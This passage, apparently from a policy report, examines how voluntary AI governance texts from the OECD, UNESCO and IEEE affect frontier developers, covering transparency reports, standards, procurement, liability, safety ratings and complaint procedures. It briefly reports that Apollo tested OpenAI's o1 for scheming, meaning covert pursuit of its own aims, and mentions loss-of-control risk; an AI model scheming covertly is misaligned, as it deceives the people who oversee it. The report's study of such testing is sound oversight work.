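Some of the vagueness is in the frameworks themselves, so copying more of them into the reports would not remove all of it. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, called on OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and on Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

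### Three answers on outside testing

The differences are larger on outside testing, which the OECD asks about in two questions. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and two independent organisations, METR and Apollo, as its testers. It said that Apollo tested its o1 model for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims, and that METR tested how well the model could work autonomously and carry out AI research. Before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI also worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. Readers can check these claims against the testers' own publications.

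Google wrote that "domain experts and a government body" had tested Gemini 1.5, but did not name them. It disclosed that the groups designed their own tests, and that some worked full-time while others spent only one or two days a week on the testing. Part-time testers can miss a lot, but without the names, nobody outside Google can ask the testers whether they had enough time or access.

Anthropic again referred readers to its hub. The hub may contain a better answer than either competitor's, but it can change after the report's date. The hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page now describes a compliance framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that was signed in September 2025, five months after Anthropic filed its report. Someone who follows the report's links today would therefore need an archived copy to see what Anthropic was telling the public in April 2025.

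Anthropic disclosed more where it wrote its own answers instead of linking to a page. It reported, for instance, that all staff learn about its safety framework when they join. Linking to one page that the company keeps current is defensible, since Anthropic publishes under several voluntary commitments and separate copies could start to contradict each other, as OpenAI's answer shows. But a link to a page that changes doesn't preserve what was true in a given year, which a yearly report is supposed to record.

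### What the OECD found

The OECD analysed 20 of the first-round reports in September 2025. It presented the results as preliminary in *How are AI developers managing risks?* and summarised them in a blog post, *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms had more advanced evaluation methods and concentrated on risks to society, and a few organisations were looking into security concerns related to artificial general intelligence. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Watermarks and similar tools for identifying AI-generated content were still uncommon.

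These findings fairly reflect what the participants chose to write, but the OECD sometimes claimed more. Its announcement of the study began by stating that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure (OECD (2025)). The evidence was a set of self-reports whose substance the OECD does not verify, so it shows only that developers reported taking such steps. The blog post also states that investment in AI safety is growing, and an earlier post on the first 19 reports, the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, found that transparency about limitations and risks was increasing. A single round of reports can't establish a trend unless the companies supply figures for earlier years.

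Participants told the OECD that reporting had helped them clarify roles and improve communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible, particularly for companies that had never written their practices down in one place. The benefit is probably smaller for a frontier developer that already has a safety framework and staff to maintain it.

### What an independent study found

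Bogen and colleagues work mainly at two American research organisations, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people in the AI field and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. The survey drew 110 responses, but the team recruited through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the respondents don't represent the whole field. About half had heard of the framework without knowing it in detail. That is low awareness among people who follow AI professionally, given that the framework is meant to build public trust.

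The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links to other documents. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information about particular models, and one wrote mostly about a single model. Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans.

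Bogen and colleagues suggest that foundation model developers under intense public scrutiny may "paradoxically provide less granular information" and send readers to documents they control, even though they have the staff to answer in detail. The three reports from April 2025 partly support this. Anthropic's fits the description well, but OpenAI's answer on outside testing was fairly specific. Bogen and colleagues also partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether an organisation does something but not how.

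The study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and that one team member had taken a job at Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. This conflict of interest makes its criticisms of large developers easier to trust, but perhaps makes its generally favorable view of the framework a little harder to trust.

Bogen and colleagues summarise a smaller study by researchers at the University of Tokyo. The researchers interviewed 11 participating organisations, most of them Japanese, and proposed a system for scoring the reports, but the participants objected.

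### How much is an unverified report worth?

Developers choose whether to report to the OECD, what to include and how to describe it, and nobody checks the reports, so it would be naive to treat one as evidence that a model is safe. The format also favours good news, because several questions cover a developer's research and its work for the public good, and none covers what went wrong in the past year. A company with nothing reassuring to report can stay out, as Meta and xAI have, without giving a reason.

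The main reply, that a common set of questions makes companies comparable, is partly true in that readers can compare how open the companies are. The three answers on outside testing show that OpenAI named its testers and Google did not, and a customer or journalist can ask Google why. But openness is an imperfect guide to safety, because Google's unnamed testers may have been more thorough than OpenAI's named ones. Comparing safety would take figures, such as how often testers got past a model's safeguards under similar conditions.

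First-round participants strongly objected to any ranking of reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty and discourage others from reporting. Their concern is reasonable, because a developer that published a 4% failure rate would look worse than one that published nothing. A scoring system could avoid this by giving credit for disclosing the rate, whether high or low. Bogen and colleagues also note that companies may oppose closer comparison because it would expose their own gaps. Some companies help shape the framework. Microsoft, for example, took part in the informal task force that developed version 2.0, according to IT Brief Australia.

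The other reply is that the reports create a public record. A company can rewrite its own website at any time, but the 2025 reports were still in the OECD's register after the 2026 ones appeared. If OpenAI were to deploy a model with a "High" score and inadequate safeguards, critics could quote a dated statement that OpenAI had attested to be true. OpenAI's safety framework currently contains the same commitment, but the report would become useful if OpenAI later weakened the framework. The register preserves very little when a developer answers with links, which is the strongest reason for Bogen and colleagues' recommendation that companies answer within the form, even by pasting in existing text. They also want companies to state which parts of a report an outsider has audited and what the auditor found.

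Version 2.0 may improve reporting. It has a more structured format, separates the questions for model developers from those for companies that only deploy AI, and takes account of AI agents. Readers can also compare the two rounds of reports to check whether a developer has become more specific or dropped a commitment. The OECD plans a new analysis of reports it received by 1 September 2026. Because it changed the questionnaire between rounds, its analysts will have to work out which differences come from the companies and which from the new questionnaire.

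## How do non-binding texts change what developers do?

A voluntary text can't compel a developer to do anything, so its effect depends on people who have some power over the developer. Legislators can copy it into law, regulators can accept it as proof of compliance, and customers can demand it. Judges and insurers can compare a company's conduct with it, and managers can adopt it as company policy. The OECD's text has clearly changed the wording of laws, but there is much less evidence that any of the three sets of texts has changed how a frontier developer trains, tests or releases a model.

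### Lawmakers copy the text

A legislator who borrows an agreed definition saves work and makes compliance easier for companies that operate in several countries. The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best example. According to Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the EU's AI Act, the Act's definition should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations working on AI". Article 3(1) of the Act repeats most of the OECD's wording.

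| Element | OECD definition (2023) | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | A machine-based system | The same |
| Objectives | "Explicit or implicit" | The same |
| Core ability | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same |
| Autonomy | Varies between systems (in a separate sentence) | Part of the definition: the system works with "varying levels of autonomy" |
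| Adaptiveness after deployment | Varies between systems (in the same separate sentence) | A system "may exhibit" it |

The EU's main change to the OECD's definition of AI was to require autonomy, which the AI Act's recital explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". Under the OECD's text, a system with no autonomy can still count as AI. The recital also excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act doesn't cover an office program that emails a reminder every Friday. Frontier models easily meet both definitions.

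The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) start from the point that the Act covers only systems that meet the definition. Wording that diplomats agreed on in a non-binding text therefore helps determine whether a company has legal duties under the Act.

Other lawmakers have borrowed the OECD's definition. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, uses it almost word for word in its convention on AI. *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), a post on a data protection blog, describes the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD lists Japan among the places building OECD definitions into their rules.

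Soft law is easy to revise, which is one of its main advantages in a fast-moving field, but revisions do not carry over to statutes that copied the earlier text. In 2020 the US Congress passed a law that defines AI in the OECD's 2019 wording, including the phrase "human-defined objectives". The OECD removed that phrase in 2023, but this did not change the US statute.

The more serious limit is that lawmakers have copied the OECD's definition of AI much more faithfully than the principles. The EU's rules for frontier developers are in a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which the Council and the European Parliament added to the Commission's original proposal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the Act's timetable, the Act regulates these models "according to their capabilities". Neither UNESCO nor the OECD bases any duty on capability, so the EU had to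 write this part itself. The OECD defined what counts as AI but left open what a company with a very capable model should do.

### Standards become a way to show legal compliance

A technical standard can gain legal effect without becoming compulsory. EU product law usually states what a product has to achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards. A company may ignore the standard and prove that it complies another way, but if it follows a standard the EU has formally recognised, authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who would have to show that the company does not comply.

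A standard earns this status in five steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, setting out which legal requirements the standard should cover. Only three bodies qualify: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI.
2. Experts write the draft. For AI they work in JTC 21, a committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts apply through their national standards body. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft.
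3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the Act.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption begins only then.

The Commission has asked for AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first, on quality management, in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that EN 18286 became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published the reference. That was more than five years after JTC 21 began work. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the standards bodies were still drafting when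 the Act entered into force in August 2024.

#### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known AI standard outside Europe's own system. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and regular reviews an organisation uses to control its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The certificate covers how the company manages its work and doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

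ISO/IEC 42001 also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The European Commission found that its goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a separate standard, EN 18286. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to manage risks to its own aims as well as to other people, whereas the Act exists to protect people from the product.

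CEN and CENELEC are separately considering ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* lists it as unpublished, with publication planned for January 2028. Publication alone wouldn't create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission would also have to accept the standard and list it in the Official Journal.

#### Where this leaves the IEEE

An IEEE standard could gain legal effect under the EU AI Act only indirectly, because the IEEE is not one of the three European standards bodies. ISO and IEC have adopted IEEE 7000, which covers ethical design, and these European bodies can adopt international standards in full. CEN and CENELEC would have to adopt it, and the Commission would have to find that it satisfies a specific requirement of the Act. That finding would be hard to obtain, because IEEE 7000 lets each team choose its own values and thresholds,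 while a regulator needs to know that the result reaches a legal minimum.

The Act treats software that ranks job applicants as high-risk. If a company selling such software follows EN 18286, an authority that doubts its quality management has to show what is wrong with it. If the company follows IEEE 7003 on bias instead, it can put that work in its file, but it has to make the case that it has met the Act's requirements on data. The authority may well accept that case.

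#### The gap for frontier models

*Article 40* of the AI Act allows the presumption of conformity to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. But the standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes the first one as particularly relevant to providers of those systems. Developers of general-purpose models have a Code of Practice instead. The Commission has endorsed the Code as a way to help them comply, but describes the presumption of conformity as unique to harmonised standards.

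The strongest known method of giving a voluntary standard legal force has little effect on frontier AI at present. It may affect frontier developers indirectly, through their customers. A company that builds a high-risk product on another developer's model needs documents and test results from that developer to satisfy its own quality system.

The method also gives private drafters considerable influence over what the law means in practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that the drafting of AI standards was not open and inclusive enough. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

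### Buyers ask for it

A customer can write a voluntary text into a contract and sue if the supplier breaks it.

Web accessibility shows how strong this route can be. The World Wide Web Consortium, a voluntary body, writes guidelines called WCAG on making websites usable for disabled people. Since January 2018, websites and software bought by US federal agencies have had to meet version 2.0 of the guidelines, with some exceptions. This gave software companies that wanted federal customers a commercial reason to make every button work with a screen reader, and their private customers got the same improvement.

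The guidelines suit procurement because a tester can check them one by one and assign a level. The transparency levels in IEEE 7001 have a similar form, so a ministry could reject bids that fall below a set level. The OECD principles are much less useful in a tender because every bidder could promise to provide "meaningful information" and avoid "unreasonable" risks, which wouldn't help the ministry compare bids. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment falls in between because it produces written answers but has no pass mark.

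Procurement also works best when the buyer is large. A national government may be able to get test results from a frontier developer, or notice before a model changes, while a single hospital mostly has to accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. Even a government usually buys access to a model that the developer has already trained, so its contract can affect monitoring, support and documentation more easily than training.

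Large buyers can also lead a developer to move away from its ethical commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, and now actively seek defence partnerships. A defence ministry may have strict requirements of its own, and some military uses are easy to justify. But the example is a reason not to assume that more power for buyers means closer attention to UNESCO's or the OECD's principles.

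### Courts and insurers treat it as evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, the court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care. Judges rarely know how a careful AI developer behaves, so either side may offer a published standard as evidence. Suppose the pharmacy chain's chatbot fails to give a customer the emergency number after an overdose. The customer's lawyer could point to a standard that calls for testing such cases and ask why the chain hadn't tested them. If the chain had followed the standard, it could use the same document in its defence.

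A standard of this kind is evidence, and the court makes the final decision. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A frontier developer that released a model with a known flaw could therefore not defend itself solely by arguing that its competitors' models were just as bad.

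Legislators can make the effect of a standard more predictable. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, gave companies a defence if they found and fixed a violation themselves and otherwise complied with ISO/IEC 42001, the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST, or a comparable recognised framework. An IEEE document could qualify as comparable, but a company relying on one would have to persuade the court that it did.

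Insurers also need evidence, because they have to price a risk before any harm occurs. In the 1890s, American fire insurers supported tests of electrical equipment, and the testing house that ran them became Underwriters Laboratories. An insurer that covers AI products could likewise charge less if a company holds a certificate or follows a fail-safe standard such as IEEE 7009, but it would need some reason to believe that companies following the standard have fewer or cheaper accidents. Fire insurers could count fires, but claims data can't show whether a standard prevents a frontier developer's worst possible accidents, because these are rare or have never happened.

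The three sets of texts differ in how much they would help a judge. The OECD's statement that systems should pose no "unreasonable" safety risks mostly repeats the question the court is trying to answer. A "shall" requirement in an IEEE standard is much more useful, because a witness can testify whether the company met it. But a cautious lawyer may advise a developer not to adopt such a detailed standard, because any lapse would then be easier to prove.

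### Companies cite it in their own policies

A company can also adopt a text voluntarily and turn its clauses into internal rules. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) singles out as good practice an Anthropic web page that lists the company's commitments, matches them to its actions, and shows where the commitments overlap. One overlap is risk assessment, which appears in the company's commitments to the White House, the G7 code of conduct and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

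All of these are narrower than the OECD principles and are directed at companies that develop advanced AI. Narrower commitments are easier for a company to act on, because a manager can assign someone to carry out a red-teaming commitment but would struggle to assign "human-centred values". The OECD's influence on such a page comes partly through the G7, whose code builds on the OECD principles.

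The Seoul commitments probably did more than the older texts to shape what frontier developers publish, because they centre on safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has published technical reports on how to implement such frameworks. But some signatories did not follow through. In mid-2026, two years after Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Mistral signed in Seoul, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no published safety framework and told Mistral to publish a full one.

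DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which did not sign, had no published framework either. So none of the leading Chinese developers in the index had a safety framework in which to cite UNESCO or the OECD. The reviewers attributed these companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment, so national rules appear to matter more there than any voluntary text.

Law is also changing what American companies put in their frameworks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. Developers can discuss IEEE and ISO standards to meet this requirement, but they choose which standards to include and could truthfully describe a very limited use of them. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks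 as American and European compliance deadlines approached. That timing suggests that the deadlines influenced these changes more than principles from 2019 or 2021 did.

Citing a text shows little about what a company does, because the company can interpret its commitments generously. Wang and colleagues report that Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. They also report that Salesforce counted its bug bounty programme without specifying that the programme covered its AI systems.

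Citing the OECD principles changes how a company works when the company turns them into specific procedures. For example, a framework might apply the OECD's clause on overriding systems by stating who can withdraw a model, how quickly, and on what evidence. Engineers can ignore a reference that appears only in the framework's introduction.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

Laws, contracts and policies are fairly easy to trace because they leave documents behind. Engineering decisions are harder to observe, but experiments are one way to study them. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional association that, like the IEEE, publishes ethical guidance for its field.

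The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others learned that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 short scenarios, most drawn from news stories or from real dilemmas that developers had discussed online.

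The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. In one scenario, participants chose between copying company source code to a personal hard drive to work at home and staying late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the source code, as did six of the 56 who had not.

A news story seemed to matter more. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated on pollution tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write such software, while students who didn't mention it were more willing. But the researchers didn't randomly choose which students knew about the scandal, so those who remembered it may already have cared more about ethics.

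The experiment is useful, but readers can easily read too much into its null result. With about 50 professionals in each group, it was likely to detect an effect only if the effect was large, roughly 25 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment tested whether the code adds anything to a general appeal. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work under a deadline. McNamara and colleagues also note that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect.

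The result applies only partly to the UNESCO, OECD and IEEE texts. It suggests that publishing principles and asking engineers to read them won't change much. It doesn't test IEEE 7000, which has a team hold meetings and fill in a register, or a company rule that stops a release until someone has signed off the tests. If voluntary texts do influence engineering, it is probably through procedures like these.

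### Scoring companies against their promises

Wang and colleagues looked at companies instead of individuals. The Biden White House had obtained eight commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included red-teaming, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can do. They are a good test of soft law in general because they were much more specific than the OECD principles and named companies had made them to a powerful government.

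The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people scored every item separately and agreed on about 76% of them. The whole team then discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%.

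Security of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The study gives that average as 17% in one place and about 23% in another, because it lists Palantir once with no points and once with full marks. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect. Others may have good security but prefer not to describe it, since the details could help a thief.

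The highest average was 92%, for marking AI-generated content, but half of the companies got their points because they had no models that produce sound or images, so the commitment didn't apply to them. All 16 companies also got points for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute.

The indicators that few companies met were more informative. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Giving outsiders access to a model takes staff time and may produce unwelcome findings, so it is better evidence of changed conduct than a blog post. The agreements also fit what the companies had promised a year earlier, but the companies might have signed them anyway.

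The scores mainly measure disclosure, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a company with careful but undisclosed practices could score badly. A company could also score well despite contradictory practices. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study also has no scores from before the commitments and no comparison group of companies that made none, so it cannot show how much the commitments changed what companies do.

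### The 2026 safety ratings

The Future of Life Institute's ratings of July 2026 are more recent and cover conduct more broadly. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. They worked from public documents, test results and the companies' answers to a survey. One of the seven, Yi Zeng, belongs to UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade in the 2026 AI Safety Index, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Their scores were 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, 2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

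The companies graded by the Future of Life Institute did much better at publishing information than at showing that they could handle the most serious risks. In the institute's two-page summary, the best grade for sharing information was a B+. The best for existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI, was a D+, and six of the nine companies got an F. The full web version gives the best existential safety grade as a C-. The voluntary texts are similarly unbalanced, with far more about transparency than about loss of control.

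The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do. Neither the OECD nor UNESCO had asked for them. A developer can drop such a pledge and still claim to follow every OECD principle, because no principle specifies when a company should pause.

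The institute behind these ratings campaigns on AI risk and chose the indicators, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give them. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The index was not meant to measure compliance with the UNESCO, OECD or IEEE texts, so its grades don't prove that a company breached one of them or that one of them helped.

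Businesses in general show a similar gap between policy and practice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but that progress is uneven and slower than the spread of AI. A voluntary text would probably influence policies first, because they take little effort to write and can borrow its language.

### Why cause is hard to show when companies help write the texts

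Even if every frontier developer did exactly what the OECD recommends, that would not by itself show that the recommendations changed their behaviour, because industry was involved in writing them. The OECD based its first draft on the work of more than 50 experts, including people from companies, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Companies also take part in IEEE working groups, the European committee on AI standards and UNESCO's business council.

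Companies are more likely to accept a text they helped write, but their representatives will favour wording that fits what they already do. A company that later complies may therefore not have changed its practice.

OpenAI hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4, or attack it to find flaws, before releasing it in March 2023. That July, it promised the White House that it would use outside red-teamers. Wang and colleagues rightly gave the company a point for keeping this promise. The promise came too late to be the reason OpenAI started red-teaming, but it may have made the practice harder to abandon and encouraged other companies to copy it.

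The companies that sign a text also differ from those that don't. In the White House study, the seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the commitments more closely. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%, but the members are among the largest and most closely watched AI companies and have the most staff to write reports.

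Timing also makes the texts' influence hard to isolate. The OECD published its principles in 2019, and Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its conduct before and after their publication can't be compared. Over the same years, developers have faced new laws, lawsuits, worried employees, demanding customers and competition. Any of these could explain a change that followed a text's publication.

The same difficulties make it wrong to conclude that the texts have had no effect. A principle could influence a law that changes what an engineer does, even if the engineer has never heard of the OECD. Someone at a company might also have won an argument for more testing by citing an international text. A score based on public documents would miss both effects.

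Researchers would learn most from changes that required a company to spend or give up something and that its staff can date. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within about six months of making a commitment, and make clear what they did differently because of it. A developer that had changed its practices could do this in a paragraph by naming a test it added, a release it delayed or a feature it withdrew, and the clause that led to the decision.

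## Who checks compliance, and what happens when a text is ignored?

No outside body routinely checks whether frontier developers follow the UNESCO Recommendation, the OECD AI Principles or the IEEE's standards. UNESCO and the OECD mostly review governments, and IEEE assessors examine a product only when its maker asks them to. The closest thing to an office that handles complaints about companies exists under a different OECD text, the guidelines for multinational enterprises.

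### UNESCO: states assess themselves

Under paragraph 131 of the Recommendation, states should "credibly and transparently monitor and evaluate" their own policies on AI ethics, and UNESCO supplies methods and collects results. Paragraph 134 lists bodies that could do this, such as an ethics commission or an observatory, but states only "may wish to consider" them. Governments also write the reports that UNESCO's Constitution requires.

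The UNESCO Recommendation addresses companies less directly than states. Under paragraph 58, states should encourage companies to consider appointing an independent AI Ethics Officer to oversee impact assessments and audits. A developer that considered the idea and rejected it would still be in line with that paragraph. Paragraph 133 mentions evaluations of private institutions, but it includes self-evaluations and doesn't name an evaluator.

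UNESCO's main tool for checking progress is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, which countries use to assess their laws, institutions, education and infrastructure for AI. Chile was the first country to finish an assessment and publish the report. According to Indice Latam, UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, Foresight, which worked with a government ministry and took less than a year. Indice Latam reported that about 50 countries were using the method, 14 of them in Latin America. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at nearly 60, "largely in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America". Those are countries UNESCO has worked with, so the number of finished reports is probably lower.

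India, which has a larger AI industry than most of these countries, launched its report at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). UNESCO prepared the report with India's IT ministry and national AI programme. It also worked with El Salvador's national AI agency on that country's report. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes El Salvador as a regional leader on the readiness indicators, with strong data protection and cybersecurity laws.

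A ministry makes sense as a partner because it knows the laws and will have to act on the advice, but it also has an obvious interest in a flattering report. The larger limit is that the method assesses only the state, so a country could get a very good report without anyone having looked at how a single AI company behaves.

The ITU also writes that the Recommendation "commits all 194 Member States" to its principles. That is too strong for a voluntary text.

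States meet at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, but the latest forum does not appear to have reviewed how well they apply the Recommendation. It was the fourth since 2022 and ran in Riyadh until 17 September 2026, with Saudi Arabia as co-host. About 60 ministers and international representatives took part. UNESCO's deputy director-general, Asa Regner, told delegates that AI was advancing at unprecedented speed "while governance struggles to keep pace", according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). A closed ministerial session adopted a joint declaration. According to the summary in allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), it calls for more international cooperation, continued reliance on the Recommendation and more UNESCO help with national strategies. The summary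 mentions no review of any state's record in applying the text, and a closed session is an unlikely setting for one.

The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, which released a preliminary report in July 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met that month (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). The panel can usefully publish evidence of harm, but gathering evidence about AI in general is different from auditing a company.

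### The OECD: reports and a monitor

The OECD's next report to its Council on the AI Principles is due by 2029. Like the 2024 report, it will probably rely mostly on information governments provide about themselves.

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which does cover companies. An entry from May 2026, the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Data Sharing With Meta and Google* (2026), describes a California class action alleging that OpenAI built Meta's and Google's tracking tools into ChatGPT and passed on users' sensitive questions through them without consent. The entry includes an AI-generated summary, an explanation of why the monitor classes the event as an incident or hazard, and a warning that none of this represents the OECD's official views. The monitor is a sorted archive of news that can help researchers find patterns, but an entry is not a finding that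 OpenAI broke Principle 1.2 on privacy, and nobody at the OECD is responsible for making one.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

The *OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct* cover matters such as human rights, labour, bribery and consumer protection. Like the AI Principles, they are voluntary for companies, but every government that adheres to them must set up a National Contact Point (NCP) to handle complaints. There are 51 NCPs. Individuals or organisations from any country can complain to an NCP about a company operating in or from the NCP's country, according to the OECD's *2024 National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct in a changing landscape* (2025).

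A complaint has up to five stages:

1. If several countries are involved, their contact points agree on which one will lead. OECD Watch's *The OECD Guidelines and complaints* allows about two months for this.
2. The lead contact point decides whether to accept the complaint. It takes about three months, though some have taken much longer, according to OECD Watch's *Stage four initial assessment*.
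3. If it accepts, it offers mediation, which either side can refuse.
4. It publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations.
5. It may later check whether the company has followed them.

No contact point appears to have decided a case about how a frontier developer trains, tests or releases a model. OECD Watch's *Complaints database* shows that only 25 of the 51 publish a permanent record of every complaint, so this is hard to confirm. At least one complaint against OpenAI went instead to independent experts who report to the UN, and who also cannot order a company to do anything. That complaint, described in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures*, alleges climate-related harm to human rights.

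A recent Australian case shows roughly what a complainant can expect, though it did not involve an AI product. In October 2025 a former manager in the Philippines complained about three Australian companies, alleging that they had run a sham employment structure and dismissed him for reporting it. According to the Australian National Contact Point's *Final Statement* (2026), published eight months later, the examiner accepted that he had a relevant interest and that some of the issues were material and substantiated. The examiner rejected the complaint because he was already pursuing the matter before many other agencies (one company counted 14) and the complaint kept changing. The statement does not name the companies or include a finding on whether they behaved properly.

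The examiner added an annex on generative AI in complaints. AI tools can help people who lack money or write in a second language, but the tools also invent quotations and rules. The complainant in this case had cited five paragraphs of a tax chapter that has only two. The examiner suggests that complainants sign a statement that they have checked every word, and recommends that contact points follow the OECD AI Principles when they use AI themselves.

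Older evidence on results is discouraging. SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* reports a study by OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, which classed 13% of complaints as producing lesser benefits, such as an improved company policy. Most contact points were reluctant to judge a company that refused to take part. OECD Watch advocates for complainants. Its study also predates the 2023 update of the guidelines, so the figures may have improved. The OECD now runs peer reviews of contact points, as OECD Watch had called for, but assessing companies is still left to the contact points.

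### What the AI due diligence guidance adds

A complaint has to rest on the guidelines for multinational enterprises, because the AI Principles have no complaints procedure. The OECD (2026) has linked the two in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which two of its committees approved in January 2026. Due diligence here has six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into company policies and management systems.
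2. Identify and assess actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent and reduce them.
4. Track the results.
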